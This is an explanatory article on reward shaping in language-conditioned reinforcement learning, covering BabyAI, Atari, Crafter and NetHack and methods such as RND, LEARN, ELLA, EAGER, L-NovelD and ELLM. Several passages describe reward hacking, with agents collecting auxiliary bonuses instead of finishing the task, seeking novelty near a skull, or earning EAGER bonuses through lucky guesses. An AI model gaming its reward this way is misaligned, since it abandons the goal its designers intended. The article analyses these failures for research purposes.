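# Reward shaping in language-conditioned reinforcement learning, and how added rewards diverge from the goal

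## What is a language-conditioned agent, and why is it given extra rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and from time to time receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. In language-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives an instruction in natural language, such as "go to the red ball", and earns reward for carrying it out.

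Such an agent usually gets no reward until it has finished the whole task. Early in training it almost never finishes, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore use reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards along the way, such as for reaching the ball or entering a room it has not seen before. But the agent may learn to collect these rewards and neglect the task.

### States, actions and returns

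An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes where every wall, object and creature is and what the agent is carrying. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. Often the agent sees only part of the state, so Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, let it choose based on all the observations it has received so far. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually written $\pi$. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each action. Training changes the network's parameters.

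One attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, death or the time limit, is an episode. The return of an episode is

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.89 after 12 steps and for 0.28 after 128. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, averaged over whatever is random in the environment and in the policy itself. Training has no other target. Whatever raises the return counts as an improvement, whether or not anybody wanted it.

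### A goal in words

In language-conditioned reinforcement learning, the reward depends on an instruction. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) defines the reward as a function $R(s, a, g)$ of the state, the action and the instruction $g$, which the policy also takes as input. The same action in the same state can therefore earn a reward under one instruction but not another, and a single policy has to handle all the instructions. *EAGER* (Carta, Lamprier and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this setting from language-assisted reinforcement learning, where text such as a game manual can help the agent learn but does not define the task.

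*ELLA* also gives the example instruction "put the red ball next to the green key". The agent starts in a small room where the ball, the key and some irrelevant objects are placed at random. It has to find the ball, walk up to it, pick it up, carry it to a free cell beside the key and drop it there. The instruction doesn't mention walking to the ball or picking it up. An untrained network also doesn't connect the word "red" with any colour on the grid, so the agent has to learn that connection from the reward too.

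The environment here is BabyAI, which Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, built to measure how much training it takes to learn to follow instructions. A checking program, the verifier, decides whether the agent's actions have fulfilled the sentence. In the version that Mirchandani and colleagues used, success at step $t$ pays

$$20 \times \left(1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{H}\right),$$

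and anything else pays 0. $H$ is the largest number of steps allowed, 128 for this task in a single room. (Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give the formula without the factor of 20, which only changes the scale.) An agent that finishes at step 12 earns 18.3, and one that finishes at the last moment earns 2. An agent that carries the right ball across the room and drops it one cell short of the key earns nothing, exactly like an agent that spent the episode facing a wall. Researchers call a reward of this kind, zero until success, sparse.

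### Why chance seldom finds the reward

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. The BabyAI platform includes a scripted bot that knows the rules, and the bot needs 12.4 steps on average to complete a "put next" instruction in one room. If an untrained agent chooses among six actions (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, open), its chance of hitting on one particular 12-step solution is $6^{-12}$, about one in 2.2 billion. This figure overstates the difficulty, because many sequences succeed and the agent has more than twelve steps to find one, so it does sometimes succeed.

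They are rare enough to make training very long, though. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' agent needed between 2.19 and 2.73 million episodes to learn to carry out "put next" instructions, a twelve-step task, 99% of the time. Learning to go to a named object in the same kind of room, which takes the bot about five steps, took 0.90 to 1.11 million. Part of this training time was due to the 2018 agent rather than the task. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three minor changes to the network and cut the training needed by a factor of up to three. Even a threefold cut would leave more than 700,000 episodes for "put next" instructions.

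Learning is harder when the task has a bottleneck. An agent instructed to open a locked door must first pick up a key of the matching colour, but picking up the key earns no reward. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that random behaviour rarely completes both stages in the right order. Credit is also hard to assign. If the agent wanders for ninety steps and succeeds on the ninety-first, the reward does not indicate which of the earlier actions contributed. A small reward for picking up the right key would ease both difficulties, since it comes sooner and immediately follows the action that earned it.

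### PPO and RND

The usual learning algorithm in this work is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and making several passes over that batch to update the policy. The updates raise the probability of actions that led to more return than expected and lower the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving an action's probability by more than a set fraction (20% in the paper's best-performing setting), which keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data. When rewards are sparse, every episode in a batch may return zero. If the agent also expected zero, no action did better than expected, and the reward gives the update no direction.

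*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). A neural network with fixed random parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, is trained on the agent's past observations to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. The agent learns from the sum of this bonus and the environment's own reward. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the instruction, an agent told to move a red ball gets the same bonus for inspecting a grey box, if the box is equally new.

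### The test environments

BabyAI is one of four environments that recur in the experiments. It runs on MiniGrid, a two-dimensional grid world in which the agent sees a 7×7 patch of cells in front of it. Its instructions come from a restricted English that allows $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ different sentences, and its 19 levels range from a single object in an empty room to a maze of nine rooms with locked doors. Programs generate the tasks and check the results, so computing the reward takes very little work.

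Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues report that a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. In their experiments, PPO alone averaged 2,497 points and PPO with RND, a novelty bonus, averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human. This is the best evidence that novelty bonuses help, but the gain did not carry over to Pitfall!, another Atari game, where neither agent found any positive reward.

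Crafter, described in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), is a two-dimensional simplification of the building game Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new world of 64×64 cells, where the agent can choose from 17 actions and take up to 10,000 steps. It earns +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 for every health point gained or lost. The achievements build on one another: a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, and the furnace requires stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. Hafner's score combines the success rates on all 22 achievements over a budget of one million steps, with extra weight on the hard ones. In 2021, RND, rewarded only for novelty, scored 2.0%, barely more than the 1.6% from random actions. PPO scored 4.6% and human experts 50.5%.

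*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, into a testbed with 93 actions. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and get out again, which can take hundreds of thousands of turns. According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, agents trained from scratch struggle with NetHack because rewards are sparse, horizons are long, the game involves randomness and credit is difficult to assign. Most experiments set smaller tasks. In those of Klissarov and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a given dungeon level or for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agents that Küttler and colleagues trained found the Oracle in only one lucky episode.

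Of the four, only BabyAI gives the agent instructions. In the other three, the game sets the task, and researchers add language by writing a description of the goal or using text the game already displays, such as the messages that appear on 10 to 20% of NetHack's screens.

### Auxiliary reward, task reward, intended goal

The task reward, auxiliary rewards and the intended goal are often confused. The task reward is the reward the environment gives for completing the instruction. In the example, it is between 2 and 20, given once the verifier detects the red ball next to the green key. An auxiliary reward is one that researchers add to the task reward to speed up learning. Mirchandani and colleagues, for instance, add 0.25 when the agent completes a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball", that seems relevant to the main one. The intended goal is what the person who gave the instruction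 wants.

Papers often call auxiliary rewards "intrinsic", but they use the word in both a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, an intrinsic reward is a novelty bonus or similar reward for reaching new, varied or unpredictable states. Mirchandani and colleagues use the word this way and treat their own language-based bonus as something else. In the wide sense, it is any reward that comes from the learner's own system rather than from the environment. Carta and colleagues use the wide sense for a reward that the agent receives when a trained module can answer questions about the instruction from what the agent has done so far. Klissarov and colleagues also use it, for a reward that they derive from a language model's preferences between game messages. A finding that "intrinsic rewards" help or fail on some task therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind the experimenters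 used.

The difference between the auxiliary reward and the task reward can be called the shaping gap. The agent learns from the sum of the two, and the policy that maximises the sum need not be the one that completes the task. When Mirchandani and colleagues deliberately set their bonus too high, the agent became "distracted" from the instruction and its learning turned unstable. The RND agent of Burda and colleagues, once it had collected the game rewards it could reliably get, often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that the agent keeps receiving a novelty bonus for such dangerous moments because they are rare in its experience. The effect of a bonus also varies with the task. In NetHack, Küttler and colleagues found that RND raised the success rate at finding the stairs by 13.6 percentage points for one type of character and lowered it by 13.0 for another,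 and it made agents consistently worse at a task about finding food. Some shaping schemes, notably potential-based ones, provably leave the optimal policies unchanged. Language rewards can also produce false positives, in which the agent is rewarded for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction.

The specification gap is the difference between the task reward and the intended goal, and it exists even without shaping. NetHack's score is the plainest example. Küttler and colleagues recommend it as a measure of progress, but they note that expert players can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible. Klissarov and colleagues observed that an agent trained only on the score rushes down the dungeon to collect rewards for new levels and gold before it is strong enough to survive there. Some of that is poor learning, since the agent would have scored more by staying alive longer.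 The expert players are better evidence of the gap because their low scores don't come from a lack of skill.

In BabyAI the specification gap is narrow. The reward falls with every step, so an agent that takes 100 steps to follow "put the red ball next to the green key" earns about 6 and a quick one 18, although speed isn't part of the instruction. And if the instruction is "go to a red door", the verifier accepts any red door, including one the speaker did not have in mind. These differences matter little for the red ball task, which makes BabyAI a good place to study the shaping gap by itself. In other environments both gaps matter. A proof that an added reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged concerns only the shaping gap. If the task reward misses the intended goal, shaping that preserves the optimal policies may just lead the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner.

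## How can the instruction itself supply intermediate rewards?

An instruction contains information that a check at the end of the task doesn't use. "Put the red ball next to the green key" names the two objects that matter in a room full of others, and it implies that the agent must pick something up and put it down. A language reward is an auxiliary reward that researchers compute from the instruction, or from a language model's judgement of how well the agent is following it. It rewards the agent for acting on this information before the task is finished.

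Between 2019 and 2022, three research groups built language rewards from fairly small networks trained on recordings of the game the agent was learning. LEARN compares the agent's actions with the wording of the instruction. ELLA rewards the agent for completing simpler instructions along the way. EAGER rewards it when a model can fill in missing words of the goal from what the agent has done. Newer systems tend to use large pretrained models for these jobs, so the three are now mainly of historical interest, but their parts are simple enough to examine one at a time.

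### Scoring the mix of actions

LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) grew out of work on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the first reward is so remote that some agents learn nothing. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), A3C, an older learning algorithm, scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. Rewarding the agent for reaching certain locations got it further, but the researchers had to mark those locations by hand. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) wanted people without technical knowledge to be able to help by typing a sentence, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

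Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a stretch of play matches a description. They cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings of people playing the game and collected instructions for each clip from three crowd workers. After removing the plainly useless answers, they kept 6,870 descriptions, including those with misspellings. The classifier receives a description and an action-frequency vector, which gives the fraction of time steps on which the player took each of the game's 18 actions. Its input does not include the screen image. Matching examples pair a vector with the description of the same clip. Mismatched examples use either the description of another clip or a random vector. The training set contained 160,000 pairs.

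During reinforcement learning, the vector covers everything the agent has done since the episode began. The classifier outputs a probability $p_R$ that these actions are related to the instruction and a probability $p_U = 1 - p_R$ that they are not. The difference gives the action-frequency vector $f_t$ a score,

$$\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t),$$

and at each step the agent receives the discounted change in that score, multiplied by a constant that sets its weight against the task reward:

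$$R_{\text{lang}}(f_t) = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a jump raises $p_R$ from 0.6 to 0.7. The score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent earns $0.99 \times 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.196$. If its next action brings $p_R$ back to 0.6, it loses 0.202. This is potential-based shaping, and Goyal and colleagues prove that optimal policies remain optimal when it is added.

An action-frequency vector leaves out which objects the agent handles and the order of its actions. Suppose the agent solves the red ball task in twelve steps, with seven forward moves, three turns, one pick-up and one drop. The vector is 58% forward, 25% turns and 8% each for picking up and dropping. An agent that carries a grey box to a blue ball by a similar route gets the same vector and score, as does one that makes the same moves in a useless order. At best, LEARN could discourage the agent from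 spinning on the spot or trying to open things.

These losses matter less in Montezuma's Revenge. Goyal and colleagues point out that most objects there allow only one kind of interaction, so knowing the action already narrows down the object. Each of their 15 tasks also had a fixed start, goal and layout, so roughly the same mix of actions was right in every episode. They trained a separate policy for each task and description. The policy didn't receive the description as input, so the language affected learning only through the reward.

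Goyal and colleagues ran PPO for 500,000 steps on each task. The agent completed 903 episodes on average with the task reward alone and 1,529 with the language reward added. They call this a 60% improvement, although their figures give 69%. They ran each task 10 times without language and 30 times with it, ten for each of three descriptions, which is a lot for this field. With the language reward, the agent learned significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on 1 and no differently on 3. Its final policies were significantly better on 8 tasks and worse on none.

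The task on which learning got slower had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". For that sentence, the language reward correlated at 0.51 with moving left and only 0.07 with jumping. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the classifier couldn't separate the two because players mostly jump while moving sideways, and people use the same word whichever way the player jumps. The wording also mattered in another task, where the agent had to go left and then down a ladder. The agent learned faster with the two descriptions that mentioned both parts. The third, "move to the left and go under the skulls", was accurate but didn't mention going down. Its reward correlated at −0.63 with going down, and the agent learned no faster than it did without the language reward.

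All of these results are for short pieces of the game. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that the agent struggled when they tried to extend the method to the full game. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, attributed the earlier successes of language rewards to comparison with weak learners such as plain PPO.

LEARN also did poorly in BabyAI, where Mirchandani and colleagues rebuilt it as a baseline for ELLA. BabyAI's layout changes with every episode, so a left turn is as likely to lead away from the red ball as towards it, and action counts are weak evidence of progress. Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge that LEARN was also at a disadvantage because they trained its classifier on simple instructions such as "go to the red ball" and then used it to score longer ones such as "put the red ball next to the green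 key".

### Paying for simpler instructions

ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction) rewards results instead of actions. The agent gets a reward for completing simple instructions that help with the complicated one. To do this, Mirchandani and colleagues trained one network to detect when the agent has completed a simple instruction and another to identify which simple instructions help.

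The termination classifier takes the agent's current view and a simple instruction and outputs whether the agent has just fulfilled that instruction. Its training data came from BabyAI's scripted bot, which ran 15,000 episodes for each family of simple instructions, such as the 36 "go to" instructions possible in a single room. The last view of each episode served as a positive example, and a randomly chosen view from the same episode served as a negative one. Pairing each last view with 35 instructions that didn't fit it provided more negatives. The trained classifier was 99% accurate on a balanced test.

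The relevance classifier takes a complicated instruction and a simple one, and outputs whether the simple one should earn a bonus. At first it classifies every pair as relevant, then it learns from the agent's successes, without human labels. After each successful episode, the termination classifier lists all the simple instructions that the agent fulfilled. ELLA keeps only those that also appear on the list stored for the same complicated instruction. If the two lists have nothing in common, it stores the newer one. The relevance classifier trains on these lists at regular intervals.

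In the red ball task, the agent at first earns a bonus for walking up to any object. Suppose it succeeds for the first time by chance, after visiting the grey box, the red ball and the blue key. The next time it succeeds at the same instruction, in a room with a different arrangement, it has visited the red ball, the green key and a yellow box. Only "go to the red ball" is common to both successes. As the relevance classifier learns this, the agent comes to earn 0.25 the first time it reaches the red ball in an episode and nothing for visiting the box. "Go to the green key" can be dropped because the agent can put the ball in a cell beside the key without walking up to the key itself.

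The agent gets no bonus for picking up the ball or dropping it, since "go to" instructions don't cover those actions. ELLA allows these gaps by design. Earlier methods needed a list of subtasks that together made up the whole task, whereas ELLA needs only subtasks that help. To keep the agent from collecting bonuses instead of completing the task, Mirchandani and colleagues made each bonus small, gave it at most once per simple instruction per episode, and subtracted the bonuses again when the episode succeeded, a step called neutralisation.

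They tested ELLA on six BabyAI tasks, with three training runs per method on each, against plain PPO and LEARN.

| Task | Example instruction | Simple instructions that earn a bonus | Effect of ELLA on learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext, one room | put the purple ball next to the blue key | go to | faster |
| PutNext, two rooms | put the purple ball next to the blue key | go to | faster, with a larger relative gain |
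| Unlock, two rooms | open the green door (locked) | pick up | faster |
| Open&Pick, two rooms | open the red door and pick up the blue box | open, go to | faster |
| Combo, two rooms | any single put-next, open or pick-up instruction | go to | no gain |
| Sequence, two rooms | two instructions in a set order, such as picking up a key and then moving a box | go to | marginal gain |

The Unlock result fits the theory best, because the locked door is a bottleneck. A bonus for picking up keys brings the agent within a short step of opening the door, and after some successes ELLA narrows the bonus to keys of the right colour. The Combo result shows that an intermediate reward is useful only if the agent can reach it much more easily than the goal. Many of Combo's instructions are only to open a door or pick up a box, and once the agent has reached the object, one more action completes the task.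 "Go to the blue box" is then nearly as hard to achieve as "pick up the blue box", so a bonus for reaching the box comes hardly any sooner than the reward for picking it up.

Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that the result on Sequence was weak because irrelevant items were never removed from the lists. The task has over 1.5 million distinct instructions, so the agent rarely sees the same one twice and rarely has a second list to intersect with the first. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When they replaced the relevance classifier with an oracle, a program that always gives the correct answer, learning improved slightly on three of four tasks but showed no real difference on Sequence. Even perfectly chosen "go to" bonuses leave the agent to discover most of a long two-part task by itself.

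Mirchandani and colleagues report learning curves from three runs per method, which are too few to settle close cases such as Sequence. The clearer gains are in learning speed. When Carta and colleagues reran the ELLA code on their own Unlock task, ELLA finished training with an average reward of 0.877 and plain PPO with 0.875, out of a possible 1.

ELLA depends heavily on its termination classifier. On Open&Pick, training the classifier on 2,000 examples worked as well as using 15,000 episodes. With 500 examples the agent learned more slowly, and with 100 the classifier was only 66% accurate and the agent's learning collapsed.

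### Turning the goal into questions

ELLA still needs an expert to recognise that "go to" bonuses suit the task of moving objects and "pick up" bonuses suit locked doors, and then to produce examples of each. Carta and colleagues designed EAGER to get the intermediate goals from the instruction automatically. They borrowed the idea from research on automatic summaries, where one way to judge a summary is to write questions from the original text and test whether a program can answer them from the summary alone. In EAGER, the instruction takes the place of the original text, and the agent's behaviour that of the summary.

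EAGER makes its questions by hiding one noun or adjective at a time. "Put the red ball next to the green key" yields four:

- put the ___ ball next to the green key
- put the red ___ next to the green key
- put the red ball next to the ___ key
- put the red ball next to the green ___

At every step, a question-answering model receives each open question and everything the agent has seen and done in the episode, and outputs a probability for each possible answer. If the most probable answer is the hidden word, the agent earns a bonus equal to that probability times a constant, and EAGER removes the question from the list. Carta and colleagues scale the bonus by the probability to favour simple, direct behaviour, which should be easier for the model to recognise.

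The model can also answer "no_answer", which keeps the agent from getting the bonus for doing nothing. If the only ball in the room is red, the model could otherwise fill in "red" before the agent has moved. To prevent this, Carta and colleagues sometimes paired a recording with a question from a different goal and made "no_answer" the correct response. For example, if the bot in the recording puts a red box next to a blue ball and the question is "take the red ___ next to the blue key", the model must not answer "box". They favoured pairs of goals with many words in common because those mismatches are the hardest to notice.

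When everything works, the model gives "no_answer" to all four questions at the start of the red ball episode, and again while the agent inspects a grey box. The model can answer "red" and "ball" once the agent picks up the red ball, and "green" and "key" once the agent sets the ball down beside the green key. Each answer earns a bonus of up to 2.4 in the one-room version of this task, far more than the 0.25 that ELLA gives for reaching the ball. ELLA and EAGER both set the bonus by dividing a safe total by the number of bonuses the agent could collect in an episode, but ELLA has to allow for 36 "go to" instructions and EAGER for only four questions.

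The question-answering model learned from recordings of 30,000 successful episodes played by BabyAI's bot, 7,500 for each of four types of task. Because the bot plays more efficiently than an agent that has just started training, a model that had seen only efficient play would answer "no_answer" to nearly everything the agent did, and the agent would earn no bonus. Carta and colleagues therefore replaced some of the bot's actions with random ones in about half of the episodes, at rates of 10%, 40% or 80%, and kept those episodes only if the bot still succeeded. Agents learned faster with a model trained on these noisy recordings than with one trained on clean ones.

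In tests with four runs per method, EAGER learned faster than ELLA on the put-next and Unlock tasks. It also beat RIDE, which rewards actions that change the environment a lot and doesn't use language. On Unlock, EAGER finished at 0.890 against 0.877 for ELLA. Carta and colleagues report a p-value of $1.9 \times 10^{-31}$, which four runs per method can't support. If the standard deviations they give (0.011 and 0.0006) describe the spread between runs, the same test on four runs each yields a p-value of about 0.09. EAGER may well be better on Unlock, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

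On Sequence, ELLA performed better for the first 150 million frames, while the agent's behaviour was too erratic for the question-answering model to recognise. EAGER then overtook it, but the two later performed about equally for a long period. After 650 million frames, EAGER again did better, mainly on instructions to put one object next to another.

Removing "no_answer" slowed learning on the put-next task, and so did giving a flat bonus regardless of the question-answering model's confidence. Carta and colleagues also saved the model at several stages of its own training and used each version to train an agent. Once a version answered more than 56% of test questions correctly, the agents learned about equally well (a curve fitted to the same kind of data in the appendix puts the threshold at 52%). The less accurate versions gave more correct answers at the start of the agent's training,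 because they spread their guesses widely and were often right by luck. The more accurate versions mostly returned "no_answer" and gave no bonus, yet their agents learned faster. Withholding unearned bonuses therefore helped more than giving bonuses often. But Carta and colleagues ran this test only on the one-room put-next task, and they measured accuracy on the bot's recordings, which look quite different from the agent's early attempts.

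EAGER also needs relatively few recordings. When Carta and colleagues trained an agent to imitate the bot from the same data, it never completed a put-next task. Recognising a completed task seems to need far less data than learning to complete one. Their claim that EAGER needs half as many recordings as ELLA is weaker, since Mirchandani and colleagues had already found that ELLA could work with 2,000 examples.

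### Does training on successes prevent reward hacking?

Carta and colleagues also make the stronger claim that EAGER prevents reward hacking. They argue that because the question-answering model learned only from successful episodes, it will return "no_answer" and give no reward if the agent completes the intermediate goals without behaving meaningfully. As direct evidence, they checked a hundred episodes in which a model could have guessed the hidden word from the rest of the sentence, such as "pick up the red ball then pick up the red ball". They found none in which the model guessed correctly at the start.

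That check covers only the start of the episode, and the problem arises later. Carta and colleagues also counted how many attempts the model needed to find each hidden word, starting from its first answer other than "no_answer". In put-next tasks it needed an average of 4.37 attempts for the first adjective ("red" in the example), 2.55 for the first noun, 1.69 for the second adjective and 1.25 for the second noun. BabyAI has six colours, so pure guessing would take 3.5 attempts on average if the guesser never repeated a colour, and 6 if it picked from all six each time. The model therefore did about as well as chance on the first adjective. Wrong answers carry no penalty and the model can try again, so it can go through the colours until it reaches "red", and the agent collects a bonus that has little to do with the red ball. Tying the bonus to the model's confidence should reduce the reward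 for lucky guesses but doesn't eliminate it.

The training data also lack the cases that matter most, failed episodes, because Carta and colleagues discarded the recording whenever the clumsy bot failed. The model was therefore never trained to answer "no_answer" when an agent carries the red ball across the room and drops it one cell short of the green key. All its examples of "no_answer" are successful episodes paired with the wrong question. It was also trained only on complete episodes, but during the agent's training it has to evaluate unfinished ones at nearly every step. EAGER can't withhold rewards from all unfinished episodes, because then it would supply no intermediate rewards.

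Carta and colleagues' ablation provides the best test. When they switched off neutralisation, so that the agent kept its bonuses after a success, it learned faster at first and then got stuck, which they attribute to the bonus's influence on the final policy. If the question-answering model had rewarded only real progress, every successful episode would have collected about the same bonus, and the agent would have had little reason to settle for a worse policy. They don't describe what the stuck agent was doing, so this may not have been reward hacking in the full sense. But it does mean that training on successes was not enough to keep the bonuses from misleading the agent, and that EAGER relied on neutralisation to prevent this.

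### Subtasks without an order

None of the three methods tracks the order in which the agent should do things. This is harmless in the red ball task, because the agent can't put down a ball that it hasn't picked up. But if the instruction is "put the blue key next to the red box before you open the grey door", the agent can open the door first, which fails the task.

LEARN loses the order of actions when it converts them into frequencies, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. ELLA stores an unordered list of simple instructions and rewards each one whenever the agent completes it, and Mirchandani and colleagues leave order to future work. In EAGER, the question-answering model receives the events in sequence, and the question can contain the word "before". But EAGER hides only nouns and adjectives, so "before" and "after" are never the answers, and Carta and colleagues say that their intermediate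 goals carry no notion of order. An agent that opens the grey door too early may therefore collect bonuses for both halves of the instruction. The task reward corrects this, because BabyAI gives it only for the right order. EAGER's good results on Sequence came from the two rewards together, so they don't show that the language reward captured the order.

### Later work

LEARN's direct successors gave the classifier more information. Goyal's follow-up, *PixL2R* (2020), used images instead of action counts, so descriptions could refer to objects. It sped up learning in simulated robot manipulation, and it helped even when the agent already had a hand-designed reward for partial progress. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended LEARN by aligning video with language. On 15 tasks from Montezuma's Revenge,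 its agent succeeded more often on average than one trained with LEARN.

EAGER built on ELLA, keeping its neutralisation and its principle that intermediate goals need only be helpful. Similarly, *Improve the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning through semantic exploration* (2023) rewards the agent according to how much the answer to a question about the environment changes from before each action to after it.

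ELLA's basic scheme of setting simpler goals and checking each one has lasted best, though newer systems choose and check the goals differently. *ERA* (2025), which trains vision-language models to act in simulated homes and robot tasks, defines subgoals by fixed rules and also rewards each one only the first time the agent reaches it. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model breaks the task into subtasks, and the agent earns rewards for its progress through them. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a language model to split up the instruction and a vision-language model to check each part from camera images. The agent earns a reward only when its estimated progress exceeds the previous best. If one estimate is too high, later real progress therefore earns nothing until the estimate rises above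 that mistaken value.

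## How can pretrained models supply intermediate rewards?

LEARN, ELLA and EAGER needed new recordings for each game the agent was going to play. A large language model already has much of the knowledge those recordings provided, because its training text often describes keys opening doors and food relieving hunger. A vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images or video together with text, can score how well a camera picture matches a sentence. Researchers have used such pretrained models to propose goals, compare events in a game and judge videos of robots.

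Many of these methods need a text description of what the agent is doing. These descriptions help exploration even without a pretrained model to interpret them, so how much they help on their own is worth knowing.

### Novelty measured in words

A novelty bonus such as RND rewards the agent for any unfamiliar view. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that starts in the kitchen of a large house and must make an omelette. A bonus for new states sends it through every room, when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove. They propose instead measuring the novelty of descriptions that the environment supplies, such as "you kill the minotaur!" Many different states share one description, so an agent that seeks new descriptions has far fewer things to try.

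They added language to two existing methods. One of them, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

$$\text{NovelD}(s_t, s_{t-1}) = \max\big(N(s_t) - \alpha N(s_{t-1}),\ 0\big) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{first visit to } s_t \text{ in this episode}].$$

$N$ is the novelty of a state, measured by RND's prediction error, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The language version, L-NovelD, adds a second bonus of the same form for the descriptions $\ell$:

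$$r_t = \text{NovelD}(s_t, s_{t-1}) + \lambda\,\text{NovelD}(\ell_t, \ell_{t-1}).$$

In one of the test tasks, the agent must find a key and then pick up a ball in a locked room elsewhere. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, and that the novelty of "open the door" has fallen to 0.2 while that of "pick up the key" is 0.9. An agent that opens a door and then picks up the key earns a bonus of $\lambda(0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.8\lambda$ for the new description. Picking up the key again in the same episode earns nothing. As the agent picks up the key in more episodes, that bonus shrinks too, and the largest remaining bonuses are for rarer events, including the task's goal of picking up the ball.

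The other method, AMIGo, trains a second network, called the teacher, to set goals for the agent. Goals are positions on the grid in the original version and descriptions in L-AMIGo, where the agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a state that matches the description. The teacher earns a reward if the agent takes more than a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and a penalty if the agent reaches it sooner or never does. The threshold rises by one whenever the agent completes ten goals in a row, so the goals get harder. In the locked-room task, the teacher started with opening any door, moved on to doors of particular colours and then to keys, and settled on the ball.

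Mu and colleagues tested both methods on 13 tasks from MiniGrid and MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack, with five runs each. L-AMIGo earned 47% more task reward than AMIGo, and L-NovelD earned 85% more than NovelD. These gains are more convincing than LEARN's because the agents without language already had a strong exploration method. The advantage also grew with the size of the environment. In the smallest version of the locked-room task, the agents with and without language ended up performing equally well. Giving a fixed reward for every message failed, which is unsurprising because a task needs only 1 to 2% of MiniGrid's 652 possible messages.

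When Mu and colleagues replaced every message with an arbitrary code, removing the similarity between messages such as "go to the red door" and "go to the blue door", the agents still did well. L-AMIGo was 32% better with real words than with codes, and L-NovelD showed no significant difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from grouping states under shared labels rather than from the words themselves. Neither method can tell whether a new event is useful without trying it, but a pretrained model can help predict this.

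### Goals proposed by a language model

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model choose what the agent should try. Their method is called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). In Crafter, the language model receives a description of what the agent can see and a list of verbs, followed by the question "What do you do?" Its answers become the agent's goals. After each action, a captioning program describes what happened in a short phrase $c$. Another pretrained network, $E$, turns the caption and each goal $g$ into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ELLM compares them by cosine similarity:

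$$\Delta(c, g) = \frac{E(c) \cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c) \rVert\, \lVert E(g) \rVert}.$$

The result is close to 1 when the two phrases mean much the same thing. The agent's reward is the highest similarity to any of the $k$ current goals, provided that it exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \max_{i} \Delta(c_t, g_i) & \text{if this is above } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent sees a cow and a tree, and the language model suggests "eat cow" and "chop tree". If the agent chops the tree and the caption is "chop tree", the similarity to the second goal is 1, and the reward is also 1. If $T$ is 0.9 and the agent does something unrelated whose caption scores 0.4 against both goals, it gets no reward. ELLM also drops each goal for the rest of the episode once the agent has achieved it, so chopping the tree again brings no further reward.

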